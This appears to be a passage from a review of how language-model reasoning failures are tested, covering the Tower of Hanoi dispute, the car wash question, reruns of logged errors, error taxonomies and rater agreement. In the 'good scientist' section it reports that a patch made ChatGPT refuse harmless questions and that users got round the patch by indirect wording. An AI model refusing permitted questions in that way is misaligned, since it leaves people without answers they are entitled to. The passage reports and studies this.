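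*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses human scores to help explain a drop in model performance. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 edition, which makes it less likely that its problems were harder, although different students took part each year. Contamination is a likely explanation, because the 2024 problems had been public for longer.

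McCoy and colleagues caution that tests designed for humans mostly reveal abilities that models and humans share, and may miss weaknesses that only models have. For example, few people would think to check whether someone who can decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places can also decode one that shifts them by 12.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Because the competition results were hard to interpret, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved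 jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

Each model made 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and a simulator checked each move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without long reasoning. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, both kinds solved almost none. Near the size where they began to fail, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their length limits. Even when the instructions included a method for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same size.

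Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed much of this on the experiment. He credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point was that the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. A model that correctly identified these puzzles as unsolvable would still have scored zero on them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed the mistake. With a boat for k people, N pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or N is no more than 2k − 1, so a boat for three can take at most five pairs.

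Lawsen also argued that the scoring treated limits on output as failures of reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. He cited a model that had stopped partway through a list of moves "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he admitted he had run too few trials for a firm result.

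An early version of his reply wrongly assumed that models would write out the complete list of moves again at every step, which would have made them run out of room at seven or eight disks. After readers pointed out the mistake, he corrected the calculation. He then acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were stopping before they had to.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, and their main result still held. With eight disks, a solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens, but models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Stopping early can't explain a wrong move, because it would leave a correct but incomplete list. Models also mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11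 moves.

The program test shows that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but not that they could carry out the solution themselves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. The two results are compatible, because a model can know a method and still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. In January 2023, Bill Benzon had already logged ChatGPT's failure on a variant of the puzzle and wondered in his entry what would have happened if he had asked for a program.

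### Small errors that add up

A constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse in accuracy as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi. Five disks take at least 31 moves, so if each move has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.99³¹, or 73%. It falls to 8% for eight disks and about 0.003% for ten.

To test whether random sampling caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out the random choice of tokens as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most probable token can also be wrong.

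*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested that explanation more directly. Models had to list the first c moves for ten disks, whose labels were shuffled so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the results fitted a formula for the accumulation of small random errors, which is evidence against a sudden breakdown in reasoning on this puzzle. Accumulated errors are a less helpful explanation for River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move after about four correct ones. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of that puzzle are rare on the web, while Lawsen points out that puzzles differ in how much search each move requires.

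*LEAD* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error by giving the model the winning strategy and requiring it to write both its next move and the resulting position. A wrong move means the model has misapplied the strategy. If only the position is wrong, the model has lost track of the pieces.

Newer models still have this problem when they work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and also reported a sharp collapse on long Tower of Hanoi problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, which it calls Sol and Opus, on a different task with an adjustable number of steps. At a depth of 127, each model got 3 out of 100 answers right. At 255, Sol got one right and Opus got none. When they could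 write and run code, the models solved 44 of 50 deep problems.

### The car wash question

A user named Kevin posted a question on the social network Mastodon that became a well-known test in early 2026. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News. Many offered explanations for the error, and researchers soon turned the question into experiments.

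*The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the question's wording and distance and tested seven models. It compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word, so the models had no chance to reason first. Six of the seven preferred walking in all six phrasings, with average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

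The variations indicate that the models were mostly answering a question about distance. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model toward driving, while changes to the goal of washing the car had smaller and inconsistent effects. As the distance grew, the preference for driving rose much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. As in the mistake with the small kiwis, a detail that should not matter changed the answer.

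The text around the question can matter just as much. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials when its instructions contained only a framework for working through the situation, task, action and result, and it did so again in all 100 trials of a repeat test. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt for a commercial product, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one version and in none with another. Only 2 of the 6 correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

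These experiments all depended on Kevin posting his question. Researchers can make thousands of versions of a known problem, but those versions will not lead them to an unrelated failure that nobody has noticed. Templates also work best when a formula or a simple rule gives the right answer. They are much harder to write for errors such as ChatGPT's false biography of Mark Achbar, where someone has to check each new person's details, or for the errors Benzon reported that appeared only after long conversations.

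## Repeating old failures on newer models

A retest puts the same question to the same model again or to a newer one, whereas the experiments on siblings and car washes changed the question and kept the model. Nobody appears to have published a systematic rerun of any complete error log, including the Marcus-Davis log. The best evidence comes from Ernest Davis, who has retested several smaller collections of his own and reported both successes and failures.

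### Davis's reruns of his own tests

In the summer of 2023, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 with each of two plug-ins on 105 original high school and college problems in mathematics and science. Wolfram Alpha does calculations and looks up data, and Code Interpreter runs programs that the model writes. GPT-4 got 47 problems completely right with one plug-in and 53 with the other. The plug-ins helped, but Davis and Aaronson (2023) reported in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* that GPT-4 often had trouble formulating problems in a useful way for the plug-ins.

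In September 2024, Davis (2024) tried the same problems on o1-preview, which had no plug-ins, and counted 90 right answers, or 86%. That count includes nine problems about sets of three cities, which he did not rerun but assumed o1-preview would solve. Without them, the score is 81 out of 96, or 84%. His list of wrong answers also doesn't quite match his discussion of them, so the total may be slightly off. These flaws are small compared with the improvement from about half right. Many of the remaining errors involved spatial reasoning.

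For his next test, in June 2025, Davis wrote 17 new mathematics problems and added three from the old set. OpenAI's o3 scored between 68% and 78%, depending on partial credit. The smaller o4-mini-high scored 65% without web search and about 83% with it (Davis, 2025, *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*). Davis, who calls himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", had tried to write problems that would confuse a language model. He nevertheless concluded that it would now be laborious to assemble a large, varied collection of such problems that the best version gets wrong.

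Two of the three old problems no longer caused errors. One was about a pendulum whose cord is cut mid-swing, and an earlier model had almost solved it in 2024. The other was about the corners of a rotated cube, and the earlier model had not come close to solving it.

o3 and both versions of o4-mini-high still failed the third old problem, which is about a satellite that passes over both poles. The satellite is directly above a point at 40 degrees north, and the question is when it will next cross the flat plane that contains the circle of that latitude. At the satellite's height, being directly above that latitude is different from being in the plane, but the models confused the two. With the original wording, they treated both positions as directly above the latitude. When Davis added the earth's radius and the satellite's height, they treated both as in the plane instead.

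Performance on Davis's image prompts improved later than performance on his mathematics problems. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 almost never followed instructions about the parts of an object. In *Don't Ride This Bike!*, Marcus and Davis (2024) repeated 17 of the 2022 prompts on ChatGPT-4o in November 2024. They gave it three attempts at each prompt and explained what was wrong after every failure. It failed all three attempts on 13 of the prompts, which was only slightly better than DALL-E 2 had done in 2022.

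In July 2025, ChatGPT failed on four of the 17 prompts (Davis 2025, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*). It now drew a rabbit with four ears at the first attempt but still couldn't draw a bicycle without wheels, because it got the chain wrong. It also failed a new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Davis revised the number of failures in November 2024 from 13 to 11. He may have become more lenient about borderline pictures, since he describes one from 2024 as "arguably correct".

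The product's name was the same in both reruns, but OpenAI had replaced the image generator in March 2025. The 2024 results were therefore out of date as a description of ChatGPT-4o within months.

### Five reasons why a failure may vanish

People were already arguing in 2022 about what a rerun proves. That year, the blogger Scott Alexander reran six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in Marcus and Davis's 2020 tests. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he pointed out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that any given example was now more likely to get a correct answer, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

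New answers to old questions can't settle this argument on their own, because a failure may vanish for at least five reasons. The model may have become better at the whole type of task. The developer may have patched that one failure. The question may have entered the training data, with its answer. The product may now use a tool, such as a calculator. Or the model may simply have been lucky this time. Fresh variants of the question and repeated runs help to tell these apart:

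| Reason | Original question, many runs | Fresh variants, many runs | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Mostly right | Mostly right | Other tasks of the same type improve too |
| Targeted patch | Mostly right | Often wrong, or needless refusals | Standard wording; a sudden change after publicity |
| Contamination | Mostly right | Often wrong | The question was public before training ended |
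| Use of a tool | Mostly right | Mostly right | Errors return with the tool switched off |
| Chance | Mixed | Mixed | The old model is sometimes right too |

The causes can also combine. Davis and Aaronson published their 105 problems online in August 2023, so contamination may have contributed to o1-preview's 90 correct answers. But the 2025 models failed the satellite problem even though it had been public for almost two years, so contamination can't have been enough to solve that one. These models' scores on Davis's 17 new problems are better evidence of general improvement, though a new problem may still resemble one in a textbook.

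The effect of tools is harder to work out from Davis's results. Web search seemed to help o4-mini-high, but he could not see why it would help with the problems that only the searching version solved. The one answer that listed web references was wrong, and the references were no use for solving the problem. On one part of another problem, only the version without search was right, which Davis put down to random variation. With 20 problems, some of the overall difference could also be chance.

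### Chance and repeated runs

Rerunning logged failures would make even an unchanged model look better. Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly 40% of the time, and people try every question once and log 100 failures. If they ask the same model those 100 questions again, it will get about 40 right. A fair retest therefore has to run the old model again along with the new one.

Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models, put the car wash question to 53 models in February 2026. His *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026) reports that 11 correctly chose driving on a single run. He then ran every model ten more times, and only five of the 11 were right every time. Perplexity's Sonar, which had passed the single run, failed all ten. GLM-4.7, which had failed it, was right six times out of ten. Comparing the first run with just one of the later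 runs would have made Sonar seem to have got worse and might have made GLM-4.7 seem to have improved, although Wunderlich was testing the same models.

Ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting ten right answers in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Some reported changes are based on far fewer runs. Christopher Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, repeated a version of the question between March and May 2026 through the chat windows ordinary subscribers use. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after DeepSeek had updated it. Mistral's default model answered correctly in two of three modes in March, and its replacement answered correctly in none in May. Horrocks does not claim to know why DeepSeek's answer changed. He used only the first answer from each configuration, so either change could be due to chance.

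His results also show why a retest has to record the settings. GPT 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with extended thinking off, and all but 5.4 passed with it on. Someone who logged the failures with thinking off and retested with it on would have seen three of the four models improve, though the models themselves hadn't changed.

### The "good scientist" patch

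On December 4, 2022, the researcher Steven Piantadosi tweeted that ChatGPT had written a program to judge whether someone was a good scientist based on race and gender, and that the program chose white men. Marcus and Davis recount that OpenAI quickly patched ChatGPT to answer such prompts with a largely canned refusal. By January 2023, ChatGPT responded to the original prompt by stating emphatically that race and gender should not be used as criteria. Anyone who retested only that prompt would have recorded the failure as fixed.

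The patch removed one error, but other prompts showed that it left related ones in place and added a new kind. Some users got around it by wording their requests indirectly. Others received overly cautious replies to harmless questions. In an example that Marcus supplied for the log, ChatGPT would not draw a simple inference about a president's gender.

Someone testing for such a patch could ask for a program that picks good surgeons instead of scientists, replace race and gender with nationality, or ask for a poem instead of a program. They would also need harmless questions that mention race or gender, such as which US presidents were women. If the model had improved in general, it would handle both kinds of prompt well. A patch that reacts to certain words would let some biased requests through and block some harmless questions. Each prompt would need many runs, since a single biased answer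 or refusal could be a rare slip.

OpenAI acted on this example because it was public and embarrassing. Developers are more likely to fix published failures than similar ones that nobody has noticed, so rerunning any public log will tend to overstate how much a model has improved.

### Published questions in the training data

Publishing a question can also change later models without any deliberate repair, because the question may end up in their training data. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. A commenter objected that well-known examples were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data and suggested rewording them. Someone who had reworded a couple found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is some evidence of real improvement, but it comes from only about two questions.

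The most famous test question of this kind is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". In August 2025, the blogger minimaxir (2025) put it to ten models 100 times each, and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time. He suspected that developers had added the question to their training data, so he next asked how many times b appears in "blueberry", in 274 trials. The answer is two, and most of the models still got a perfect score, but GPT-5 Chat often answered three. Splitting words into tokens can't by itself explain why GPT-5 Chat counted correctly in "strawberry" but often failed in "blueberry", or why other models got both right.

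On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the product could "at long last" count the letters in "strawberry" and that it could solve the car wash question. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reported that when a user then asked how many r's are in "cranberry", which has three, ChatGPT answered one. TechRadar's reporter, using GPT-5.5, got the answer two, and ChatGPT also recommended walking to the car wash. The reporter suspected a fix for specific cases. That is possible, but each result rests on one answer. Years of articles about "strawberry" in the training data could also produce the same pattern, so testing variants of a question can show that a success is narrow but not whether the developer intended it.

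A larger test found no sign of special training on another famous prompt. The programmer Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and people wondered whether AI companies had begun to train for it. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models, for 1,008 pictures in total. If a model's pelicans score five points above its average and its bicycles three points below, its pelicans on bicycles should score about two points above. A much higher score would suggest special training. Willison (2026) reported that no model drew the combination significantly better than expected from its other pelicans and bicycles. With only three pictures per prompt from each model, the test could have missed a small effect.

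New questions can be too hard for a fair comparison with the original. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of five models that answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) then tested 12 models on 1,145 new tasks that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fueling an electric car at a petrol station. Opus 4.6 avoided the trap in 44.5% of them, and the best model, Opus 4.7, in 54.8%. But Wu and colleagues had kept tasks that a strong model failed and rewritten those that were easy for it. The low scores therefore don't prove that Opus 4.6 had memorized the car wash question, though they do show that a model can answer it reliably and still miss many other hidden obstacles.

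### From a bogus proof to the Riemann hypothesis

Several early entries in the Marcus-Davis log are about proofs and prime numbers. In one, ChatGPT gave a bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Davis commented that nobody could expect a language model to prove the theorem, but it should not make up a proof. In another, ChatGPT failed a simple problem about primes from the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, and in a third it listed 6 and 8 as primes.

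In June 2025, o3 and both versions of o4-mini-high gave Davis correct proofs that there is no prime p for which p + 32, p + 64, p + 128 and p + 256 are all prime.

On November 20, 2026, less than four years after the log opened, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

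The old entries still accurately record what ChatGPT did in January 2023, but they are worthless as evidence of the best current systems' mathematical ability. Anyone who used them in 2026 to argue that language models can't produce valid proofs or reason about primes would have been wrong.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of how an ordinary chatbot handles easy questions. Claude had time and Alpöge's guidance, and Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so Claude could make mistakes along the way without spoiling the result. A user who asks how many r's are in "cranberry" gets one answer, and usually nothing checks it, so a miscount can reach the user.

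Letter counting is also the old failure that has come back most often. The log of January 2023 has several examples. In early 2025, Marcus's *ChatGPT in Shambles* described how the free version of ChatGPT miscounted the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces and at one point treated h as a vowel. In 2026, a writer for the magazine The Argument found that ChatGPT still had trouble with the n's in the days of the week. None of these cases repeated the same question under the same conditions, so they show that the weakness persisted but not whether it became rarer.

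Researchers could measure how often current models fail the log's questions by running each question, and new variants of it, many times. They can no longer determine how much models have improved since 2023, because OpenAI has withdrawn the version of ChatGPT that the first contributors used, and those contributors recorded only one answer for most entries.

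## Sorting errors into types, and whether raters agree

The finding that models keep miscounting letters depends on treating a 2023 mistake about "hypochondriac" and a 2026 mistake about "cranberry" as the same type of error. Few people would object to that grouping, but most errors are harder to sort. The share of a model's errors that researchers assign to one type depends on their taxonomy (the scheme for sorting errors into types) and on who applied it.

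### Three schemes

Ali Borji sorted the examples in *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* into eleven categories: reasoning, logic, mathematics and arithmetic, factual errors, bias and discrimination, wit and humor, coding, language (syntax, spelling and grammar), self-awareness, ethics and morality, and other failures. He wrote that he had chosen the categories arbitrarily and that one failure could belong to several. The "other failures" category includes complaints about style, such as that ChatGPT is wordy and formal.

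One example under logic shows how factual and reasoning errors can overlap. ChatGPT said Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, then gave their densities as 1.33 and 0.69 grams per cubic centimeter. The first claim is a factual error, and its conflict with the figures is a reasoning error.

Marcus and Davis gave contributors to their log a list of error types ending with "other". More than a fifth of the first 97 entries have two or more labels. People chose different labels for similar errors. For miscounted letters, Davis chose "Math", a contributor named Florin chose "Logic" and Andrew Steckley chose both. Borji put a question about the letters in "strengths" under language. Davis was also inconsistent on the log's first day, when he labeled three counting mistakes "Math" and, six minutes later, labeled ChatGPT's failure to count a list of four items "Logic".

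The log's duplicate entries are a small, accidental test of whether raters agree. Davis labeled ChatGPT's answer about genes and stars as both a physical reasoning error and a factual error, while Max Little labeled it only as a factual error. The totals for each label would probably have been different if one person had labeled everything.

Song and colleagues sort failures along two axes. One is the kind of reasoning: formal (logic, mathematics and code), informal (everyday and social judgment) or embodied (the physical world, including written questions about how objects behave). The other is the kind of failure:

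- A fundamental failure comes from how models are built or trained and affects many tasks. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A.
- An application-specific limitation appears in a particular field where people expect the model to be competent, such as working out what other people believe.
- A robustness problem is unstable performance, as when a model solves a mathematics problem but fails after someone changes the names in it.

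### One medical error in each scheme

In December 2022, Andrew Sundstrom got an answer from ChatGPT that Davis logged as a simple math failure resulting in "dangerously bad medical advice". It fits twice in all three schemes:

| Scheme | As a calculation | As medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Borji | Mathematics and arithmetic | Factual errors |
| Marcus-Davis log | Math | Misinformation / factual error |
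| Song and colleagues, kind of failure | Fundamental | Application-specific |

Davis gave the entry both of the log's labels. Song and colleagues call weaknesses in counting and basic arithmetic fundamental. They say counting failures appear "at the application level" but mostly originate in the model's design and training data. Someone who sorts errors by origin would therefore call the medical error fundamental, while someone who sorts by where they appear might call it application-specific.

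It could also be a robustness problem, if ChatGPT would have calculated correctly with slightly different numbers, but one logged answer isn't enough to tell. On the other axis, the calculation is formal reasoning, but the false advice may fall outside the scheme. Song and colleagues include departures from factual correctness in their definition of a reasoning failure, yet their appendix lists hallucinations, including medical ones, among failures that are not about reasoning.

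The categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an error. "Math" is a subject, "factual error" describes what is wrong with the answer, "bias" is a kind of harm, and "fundamental" refers to a cause. If a log had a separate field for each aspect, a rater could record a faulty multiplication, a false dose and a risk to the patient without having to choose one category.

The cause would still be the hardest field to fill in. The log lists the puzzle about three stacked boxes under "Physical Reasoning" and Salsman's version with letters under "Logic". Song and colleagues' scheme would probably class the box version as embodied reasoning and the letter version as formal reasoning, although both failures may have had the same cause.

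*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, sorting more than 300 papers into nine kinds of reasoning, such as mathematical reasoning and reasoning with tools. Its list of recurring failures includes fragile multi-step inference, explanations that don't support the answer, and benchmark contamination, which can't be a label for a wrong answer because it is a fault in the test.

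### Cohen's kappa

A scheme is more useful if people who apply it separately reach the same result. The simplest measure is the percentage of errors to which two raters give the same label, but this can be high by chance when one label is very common. In 1960, Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

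Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 errors is a fabrication. They agree on 80, and each calls 80 of the errors fabrications. If they chose at random at those rates, both would say "fabrication" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both would say "not a fabrication" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had called only 50 errors fabrications, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.60.

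A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. A high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right, because two raters who misread a definition in the same way will also get one.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, show how much percentage agreement and kappa can differ. They studied AI agents on difficult questions, many in mathematics and science, and defined 17 types of error, any number of which could apply to one attempt. They picked 60 attempts recorded as failures, but dropped 18, including six whose answers turned out to be correct or equivalent to the correct one. For the other 42, two people decided whether each of the 17 labels applied, making 714 decisions in total. The two agreed on 86.8% of these, but kappa was only 0.472. Those figures imply that they would have agreed on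 75% by chance, because most labels didn't apply to most attempts and both people usually answered no.

GPT-5.6-sol, which did the labeling for the main study, agreed with the two people on an average of 88.0% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.538. This is about as good as the agreement between the two people, which was itself modest. The model agreed with one person on 91.5% of decisions and the other on 84.5%, so its results depend partly on whose reading of the definitions one accepts.

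*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, sorts errors into seven categories by their main cause. The researchers tested the scheme by having GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two human experts label a sample of 50 errors. The experts gave a single agreed set of labels, so the test doesn't show how often they would have agreed working separately. Kappa between the experts and each model was at least 0.57, and all three sets of labels matched in 68.2% of cases. The disagreements included cases in which a model misapplied subject knowledge, which could count as either a conceptual error or a reasoning error.

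### One reasoning error in twelve models

Beesetty (2026) set out to measure a reasoning error called Compositional Collapse in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. In this error, a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, a model might work out how many apples someone gave away and then fail to subtract them. Compositional Collapse at first seemed to be the most common type of failure in all twelve models studied.

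Each model attempted 22 school mathematics problems built from eight templates, with each problem given in nine of the study's eleven languages. Beesetty excluded 60 records because of technical faults, leaving 2,316 graded records, of which 1,546 were failures.

The grader was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5. It used the question, the correct answer and the model's transcript to judge whether the final answer was right. It also had to quote any evidence of Collapse, broken formatting, or Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are correct but a later mistake makes the rest wrong. A program then checked the types in a fixed order and labelled each failure with the first one that had evidence. Failures with no such evidence went into a residual category.

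Of the failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence of more than one type, and in 761 of these the two types were Collapse and Drift. A model that identifies a quantity, starts correctly and later drops it can meet both definitions.

The program checked for Collapse first. When Beesetty made it check for Drift first, Drift became the most common type in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible orders of the three types with their own tests, Collapse made up from 26.4% to 76.4% of failures and Drift from 14.9% to 64.7%, although the transcripts and the grader's evidence stayed the same.

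Claude Sonnet 5, which was grading its own work, was the exception among the twelve models. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence of more than one type, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. It is not possible to tell from the study whether its errors were really easier to classify or whether it judged its own transcripts differently.

### Human raters and the grader's instructions

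To check the grader, Beesetty recruited a native speaker of each of the eleven languages, and together they read 179 transcripts. They agreed almost perfectly with the grader on whether the final answer was correct (kappa = 0.932).

The speakers judged 142 of the answers wrong and also decided whether each of these showed Collapse, meaning that the model noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The grader found Collapse in 94 of the 142 and the speakers in 52. They agreed on 72 transcripts (50.7%), when chance alone would give 45.7%, so kappa was only 0.093.

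Either the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or the grader applied it differently from people. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 transcripts without seeing the earlier labels. These second raters marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of speakers agreed well with each other but hardly at all with the grader.

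Beesetty then gave the same grading model the instructions that the human raters had received. The table shows agreement on Collapse, leaving out transcripts that a rater marked as unclear:

| Raters compared | Transcripts | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second speakers | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| First speakers and grader, original instructions | 121 | 50.4% | 0.074 |
| Second speakers and grader, original instructions | 121 | 52.1% | 0.094 |
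| First speakers and grader, human instructions | 106 | 77.4% | 0.537 |
| Second speakers and grader, human instructions | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |
| Grader with original and with human instructions | 106 | 58.5% | 0.197 |

With the human instructions, the grader agreed with people far better than with its own earlier labels. The original instructions differed in four ways. They counted details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human version mentioned only noticing. They told the grader to look for evidence of every type in every transcript, which may have encouraged it to find some. They gave no example of Collapse, and they told the grader to judge against the correct answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

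The two groups of people may have agreed because the example of Collapse they both saw led them to the same narrow reading. If all 21 unclear cases count as Collapse, kappa between the groups falls from 0.659 to 0.467, which is still far above their agreement with the original grader.

A second model is a poor substitute for these human checks. Given the original instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.348 with the grader on the 142 transcripts, much higher than its kappa with either group of speakers, which was at most 0.090. Someone who compared only the two models would have concluded that the category was somewhat unreliable, but would not have learned that both models used it more often than people did.

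### A missing phrase in a translation

The grader found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of speakers did. Beesetty traced much of this excess to two problems. Without them, the ratio was 1.17.

In the English original of these problems, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". His 702 puppies and 99 other spotted animals make up 801 of 900 animals, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so a model that reads them correctly will count only the other 99 and answer 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages.

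The grader had the expected answer, 89%, and treated the missing spots as an oversight by the models. It found Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts on these problems, while the two groups of speakers found it in 4 and 8. One speaker in the second group wrote that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention spots.

The translation made a reasonable answer count as an error, as a faulty answer key would. The supposed error was also assigned a type, so it would have appeared in the results as evidence of how models reason. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed the mistranslation because the 13 was still there. It did catch a Chinese version of a problem that described every apartment as vacant, rather than eight in each of five complexes, which changes the answer from 40 to 500.

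The translation explains much of the grader's excess but not its poor agreement with people. Kappa for Collapse rose only from 0.093 to 0.180 without the two problems.

### Exclusive categories and overlapping labels

Song and colleagues describe their categories as "clearly complete and mutually exclusive on each axis". Beesetty's results don't directly contradict this, because Song and colleagues sort kinds of failure from published research, such as weak counting, rather than individual transcripts. Someone writing a survey can decide once that counting belongs under formal reasoning, but a grader has to decide what went wrong in each new answer, where several things may have gone wrong at once.

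Even for kinds of failure, the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Song and colleagues call cognitive biases fundamental failures that appear as robustness problems, and they describe weaknesses with particular logical relations as both fundamental and application-specific. One label might give the origin of a failure and the other its effect, but then a single axis would combine two different things.

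When an error can have several labels, the order of the tests doesn't affect the results. Zhou and colleagues allowed several labels for 2,857 failed attempts and found reasoning errors in 83.2%, repetitive cycles in 67.1% and faulty checking in 57.5%. These figures add up to about 208%, so failed attempts had at least two labels on average.

Comparisons between such percentages can still mislead. Zhou and colleagues ran three models with OpenCode and ZeroClaw, two programs that let a model use tools. On one set of questions, they found repetitive cycles in 36.8% of the failed attempts with OpenCode and 39.4% with ZeroClaw, a small difference. Within each model the gap was larger:

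| Model | OpenCode | ZeroClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi | 16.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen | 66.0% | 76.6% |

Qwen, which repeated itself most, accounted for 100 of the 253 failed attempts with OpenCode but only 47 of the 218 with ZeroClaw. This raised OpenCode's overall figure and hid most of its advantage.

Beesetty recommends four checks before comparing models by type of failure: changing the order of the tests, reporting how many failures fit more than one type, having people label a sample that includes the hard cases, and tracing any consistent gap between people and the grader to the questions that cause it. The first two need only the verdicts the grader has already given. The advice to include hard cases comes from experience with an early sample that covered only six languages, mostly ones in which the models did well. In that sample, the grader and the speakers found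 Collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), and the excess appeared only when the remaining languages were added.

The study covers only one category, which Beesetty defined, and only school mathematics. Beesetty also rated the Telugu transcripts in the first round. Raters may agree more when they use other taxonomies. The study also doesn't show whether the poor agreement would change a ranking of models, since two raters can disagree about which answers show Collapse and still find it in the same share of each model's answers. Testing this would take many more human labels per model than the 179 transcripts could provide.

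## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai and colleagues asked which errors the usual training methods would produce even under ideal conditions, rather than starting from observed errors. They concluded that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

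### Errors from pretraining

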